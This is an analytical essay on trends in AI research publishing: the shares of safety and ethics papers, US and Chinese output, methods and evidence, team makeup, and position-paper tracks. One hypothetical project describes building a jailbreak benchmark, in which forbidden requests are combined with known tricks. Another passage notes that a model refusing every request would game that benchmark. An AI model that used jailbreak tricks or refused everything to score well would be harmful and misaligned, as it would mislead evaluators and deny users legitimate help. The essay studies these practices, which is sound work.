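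The cuts came too late to explain the fall in ethics research's share of conference papers in 2025. Researchers had submitted their ICLR and ICML papers before NSF cancelled the first grants, and the NeurIPS deadline came only weeks afterwards. Losing a grant in 2025 would mostly affect papers from 2026 onwards.

Safety's share of papers rose again in 2026, to 8.3%, in the one year with figures since the changes. Removing the word from a standards agency's documents evidently did not stop people from writing papers on safety, and most of them had probably never worked with that agency.

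No comparable figure for fairness in 2026 has been published, but one could be calculated from the tracker's public data, which include an ethics and fairness class. Comparing American authors with authors elsewhere would be even more useful, because NSF's cuts should mainly affect the Americans. A fall among Americans alone would be fairly strong evidence that the cuts contributed.

Even that comparison could mislead if researchers changed their vocabulary. Someone who once sought funding to study fairness might now propose to study "reliability across populations" and run the same experiments. A keyword search would then show a decline in fairness research that had not happened. The British institute's change of name could have a different effect, since an institute for security has good reason to support work on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Conferences count both topics as safety,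 so the mix of topics within safety could change while the total stayed the same.

### China and the United States

The country figures changed more abruptly in 2025 than any of these policies could explain. Between 2024 and 2025, Stanford HAI's count of responsible-AI papers fell from 788 to 394 for the United States and rose from 322 to 812 for China.

Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. But China's rise in AI research has been more gradual. Its share of each year's 100 most-cited AI papers grew from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the United States' share fell from 64 to 46. This gradual shift doesn't explain why the number of American responsible-AI papers halved in a year when the six conferences accepted 19% more such papers in total. Far fewer AI researchers are moving to the United States than in 2017, but a drop in new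 arrivals would not halve the country's output so quickly either.

A change in how Stanford HAI assigned papers to countries, or a mistake in the 2024 or 2025 figures, seems at least as likely as a real collapse. The American figure for 2025 is exactly half the 2024 figure, which may be a coincidence. Figures for 2026 should help settle this.

Stanford HAI does not break down its topic figures by country, so it is hard to measure how a larger Chinese share of papers affects the mix of topics. The overall figures suggest little effect so far. Fairness fell from 27.8% of topic labels in 2024 to 26.3% in 2025, while security and safety rose from 35.4% to 36.5%. If China's share really doubled, and Chinese and American researchers had very different interests, these percentages should have changed more. Either the two groups divide their attention among Stanford HAI's four headings in much the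 same way, or the country figures are wrong, or some other change cancelled the effect.

Research could still change within Stanford HAI's four headings in ways the headings would not show. American civil-rights law and American courts shaped early fairness research, and a researcher in Beijing has less reason to study how a risk score treats Black defendants in Florida. Research on institutions might also change, because government institutions produced about a quarter of China's AI publications in 2024, and their staff may be reluctant to study how AI strengthens the state.

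## Methods, benchmarks and peer review

Money is one explanation for what AI researchers study, and a rival explanation is that topics do well when researchers can get a result by measuring a model within one conference cycle. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May and promised decisions by 24 September, about 20 weeks later. ICML and ICLR have deadlines at other times, so researchers with a question they can answer quickly by measurement get roughly three chances a year to publish the answer.

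### Two imagined projects

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how easily people can "jailbreak" chatbots, or trick them into answering requests their developers trained them to refuse. She writes 300 forbidden requests, combines each with 20 known tricks, and sends the 6,000 prompts to ten models. Another model judges the 60,000 answers, and she checks 500 of its judgments by hand. At half a cent per answer, the experiment costs $300. She starts in January and submits her benchmark in May.

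Another student wants to know whether a program that scores jobseekers at an employment office helps them find work. He spends nine months getting permission, a data agreement and an ethics review. He then shows the scores to only half the caseworkers and follows 4,000 jobseekers for a year, because people who find a job may lose it within months. The analysis takes another three months. With interviewers and data staff, the study costs perhaps $100,000 on top of his own salary.

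After two years he finds that 52% of the people whose caseworkers saw the scores have a job, compared with 50% of the others. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so he can't say whether the program helped.

The two students will also get different reviews. The first student's reviewers have probably tested chatbots themselves, and they can run her prompts. If they reject the paper, she can add the newest models and submit it to ICLR in the autumn. The second student's reviewers may ask what is new about his method and whether findings from one office apply to others. Both are fair questions, but he can't study a second office by the autumn.

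The student could instead use the office's old records to check whether the program underrates older jobseekers more often than younger ones. That would take a few months, and reviewers already know the formal fairness criteria he would use. The paper would be useful, but it would not show whether the program helps anyone find work. If many students made the same switch, there would be more research on fairness and less on labour and institutions, even if nobody thought fairness mattered more.

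### Evidence from models and evidence from people

Silva and Oduro recorded the methods and kinds of evidence in the safety and ethics papers they found. A paper can appear in several rows of the table.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
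| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

About 24 safety papers and 440 ethics papers included a human study. Evidence from people is much more common in ethics research, though about nine in ten ethics papers also lack it. It is even more common in the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, of which 21% use data from participants and 19% examine systems in use.

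The table would not include a small user study that authors mention only in the body of a paper. Silva and Oduro give no agreement figure for these labels. The table probably understates how common benchmarks are, because the jailbreak paper might well have gone to one of the benchmark tracks that the count excludes.

A more serious problem is that the table covers only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers reject human studies or researchers rarely submit them. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so someone could sort its submissions on social topics by type of evidence and compare acceptance rates. If human studies were accepted as often as benchmarks, reviewers would not be the main obstacle.

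The explanation also fits some topics better than others. Privacy, which researchers can define mathematically and test on a model, has 949 papers. But normative questions have 313, more than five times as many as labour, although moral arguments involve no measurement. A philosopher can write one in a few months without anyone's permission, so the deadline may matter more than the measurement. It is harder to explain why tests for deception and dangerous capabilities have only 25 papers between them, since researchers can run many of these tests on a model well within a year. Perhaps this is because much of the work appears outside conferences.

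### What authors present as merits

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues examined what researchers consider good about their own work. They took the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence and noted every quality the researchers presented as desirable.

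In the final version of the study, 96% of the papers appealed to performance, 89% to generalisation (working well on new data or tasks), 85% to quantitative evidence and 77% to novelty. None mentioned justice or autonomy. 68% mentioned no societal need, and only 4% argued rigorously that their research would meet one. The novelty was mostly technical. Very few authors claimed credit for a new philosophical argument or for applying an existing method in a new area, as the employment-office study roughly does.

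Performance in these papers consistently meant average accuracy, with every case counting equally. If a test set contains 950 young jobseekers and 50 older ones, a program that is right about every young person and wrong about every older one scores 95%. Whether that is a good result depends on how much the older jobseekers matter, but Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues found no discussion of such choices in the 100 papers.

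The most-cited papers are not typical, because people tend to cite methods they can reuse, and a reusable method has to perform well. All the papers also predate ChatGPT and the impact statements that NeurIPS introduced in 2020. The coders agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained (kappa of 0.45), but they agreed well on which were most common overall.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) covered far more papers in less depth, using word lists to look for ten values in 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, so the pattern is not confined to famous papers. Abstracts on human–computer interaction and computing ethics were less likely to mention novelty or efficiency than those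 in traditional computing fields. Word lists are a crude tool, however. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot.

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that the emphasis on performance reinforces itself by influencing what other researchers do next. That seems likely, since a published benchmark score gives the next student a number to beat, and nobody has published a comparable number for employment offices.

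### What researchers say they care about

Authors write partly to please reviewers, so their papers reflect what they think reviewers want, and they may be wrong. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in language technology about their own views and asked them to guess their colleagues' views. The respondents greatly overestimated how useful their colleagues thought benchmarks were, and they underestimated how much their colleagues valued interdisciplinary science. If that is still true, some students may be avoiding projects like the employment-office study because of a prejudice that many reviewers don't have. (Of course, a reviewer can praise interdisciplinary science in a survey and still give the next example of it a 2.)

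Surveys also suggest that researchers worry about subjects they rarely publish on. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. More than half thought that each of several scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, warranted substantial or extreme concern. Silva and Oduro counted 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse over six years, or 0.3% of the total.

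This is not necessarily hypocrisy, because respondents were asked what deserves concern, not what they themselves should study. An expert on image recognition who worries about dictators may sensibly leave them to political scientists. But that only works if AI researchers read what the political scientists write, and a newer survey, by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, is discouraging. As Markus and colleagues summarise it, AI researchers want the technology to have "human values" but pay limited attention to insights from the social sciences.

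### Who writes about society

Researchers from other disciplines could bring other methods to AI research. To see how often they take part, Markus and colleagues sorted the researchers who wrote the roughly 102,000 papers they studied into disciplines by their earlier publications. Markus and colleagues then trained a program to recognise sentences about ethical values or social issues.

| Type of team | Share of all socially oriented sentences, 2014 | Share, 2024 |
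|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists and engineers only | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| With social scientists or humanities scholars | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Other mixed teams | 25.3% | 25.0% |

The last row follows from the other two. It includes teams that combine all three groups of disciplines (computing, natural science or medicine, and social science or the humanities), so it includes some social scientists. The fall from 25.7% to 3.8% therefore somewhat overstates their decline.

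One sentence in the article seems to have the team types the wrong way round. It says that interdisciplinary teams made up a stable 75% or so of all teams, while the caption of the matching figure says that teams of computer scientists alone were the stable majority. The article's other numbers support the caption. On average, 7.8% of the sentences in papers by computer scientists alone were socially oriented, compared with 12.5% to 20.9% for the other types of team. If computer scientists working alone wrote a quarter of the papers, they would have produced at most about 17% of the socially oriented sentences. If they wrote three-quarters, they would have produced between about 53% and 65%, which fits the table much better. (The article also says that 26% of all sentences were socially oriented, which is hard to square with averages of 20.9% or less.)

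Teams of computer scientists did not become more common, so their share must have grown because they wrote more about society relative to everyone else. Teams with social scientists or humanities scholars became less common. Markus and colleagues suggest that norms in computing have changed, that researchers have moved from basic methods to applications, or that a new field of computational social science has emerged. In the last case, part of the change would only reflect how researchers are classified, because someone who studies politics but publishes mostly in computing counts as a computer scientist.

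It is also unclear how much difference mixed teams make. The share of socially oriented sentences was about 13 percentage points higher in papers by teams with social scientists or humanities scholars than in papers by computer scientists alone. When Markus and colleagues allowed for subfield, year, team size and length, the difference fell to 5.6 points, so these factors account for more than half of the original gap.

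Computer scientists working alone produced most of the papers that were strongly about gender and race, language and translation, or medical imaging. Researchers can study all three with a dataset and a score, which fits the measurability explanation. But Markus and colleagues did not record which methods the papers used, so they can't show whether computer scientists prefer the measurable parts of social questions. The program that recognised social content also counted sentences that even briefly mentioned political tweets as data. The study's list of social issues included job automation, but Markus and colleagues give no separate figure for it.

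### Position papers

Conferences have tried to include work without measurements by accepting position papers. When NeurIPS opened a track for them in 2025, it received nearly 700 submissions. After withdrawals and early rejections, 496 remained, and the chairs accepted 40, or about 8%. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

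The chairs said they had kept the number of papers low to give each one more attention. They also turned down some good papers that required specialised expertise, because those papers might have limited the discussion. That is unfortunate for a track that could introduce the conference to unfamiliar disciplines.

The NeurIPS chairs described the reviewing criteria as "more subjective than the community is used to" while the track was under way. About 35% of the reviewers did not respond, and some authors got their decisions too late to submit their papers elsewhere.

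Many people also thought the 2025 track was biased against technical topics. For 2026, NeurIPS therefore planned to recruit reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks and to bring acceptance standards closer to theirs. This should make reviewing more reliable, but it may also bring back the reviewer preferences that made a separate track necessary.

The track received 969 submissions in 2026. If it accepted them at the main track's 2025 rate, there would be about 240 position papers. The real number could easily be lower, because 273 of the submissions got the highest possible score from a program that detects AI-written text, as NeurIPS reported. The rules require people to write the papers substantially themselves. (The highest score means that the program found signs of AI in every passage, not that AI wrote every word.)

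Even 240 papers would be about one for every 22 in the main track, and many would not be about society. The chairs' examples of suitable topics include Bayesian learning and models of cells, as well as harm from AI agents.

Position papers do more to remedy the neglect of normative questions than the neglect of labour. The 2026 NeurIPS call accepts arguments from reasoning alone and methods from any discipline, so a paper on whose preferences a chatbot should follow would fit well. The employment-office study is harder to place. The student could use his results to argue that offices should stop using scoring programs until someone shows that the programs work. But if he only wants to report what happened at one office, he has no position to argue for.

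### The case for measurable questions

Researchers who prefer measurable questions can reply that they make progress on them. Anyone can rerun the jailbreak benchmark. Someone will soon notice that a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score, and will add harmless requests to detect such models. After a few years of such corrections, researchers will know more about jailbreaks. A debate about whether an employment office treats people with respect could go on just as long without either side having to change its view.

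This argument is strong, and it applies to important topics too. According to the call for position papers, an urgent cause does not excuse weak arguments for it. If 50 research groups would learn nothing reliable about a serious problem, they may do more good by solving a smaller one. Supervisors also have a duty to their students, and a two-year project that may end without a clear answer is a risky way to start a career.

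But the employment-office study has a measurable outcome. Whether someone has a job is, if anything, clearer than whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, and economists have used payroll records to follow young workers' employment month by month. The argument for measurement is therefore a reason to be careful with some questions about values and institutions, but it does not justify neglecting labour. Labour studies are difficult for a conference because they take a long time and require other people's records.

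Conferences could let researchers submit their work sooner. Some psychology journals review a study's design before there are any results, and promise to publish the study whatever the outcome. If NeurIPS did the same, the second student could submit his plan after nine months, once he had his permissions. He would then have a paper at a leading conference even if he found a difference of only two points, with a margin of error of three.
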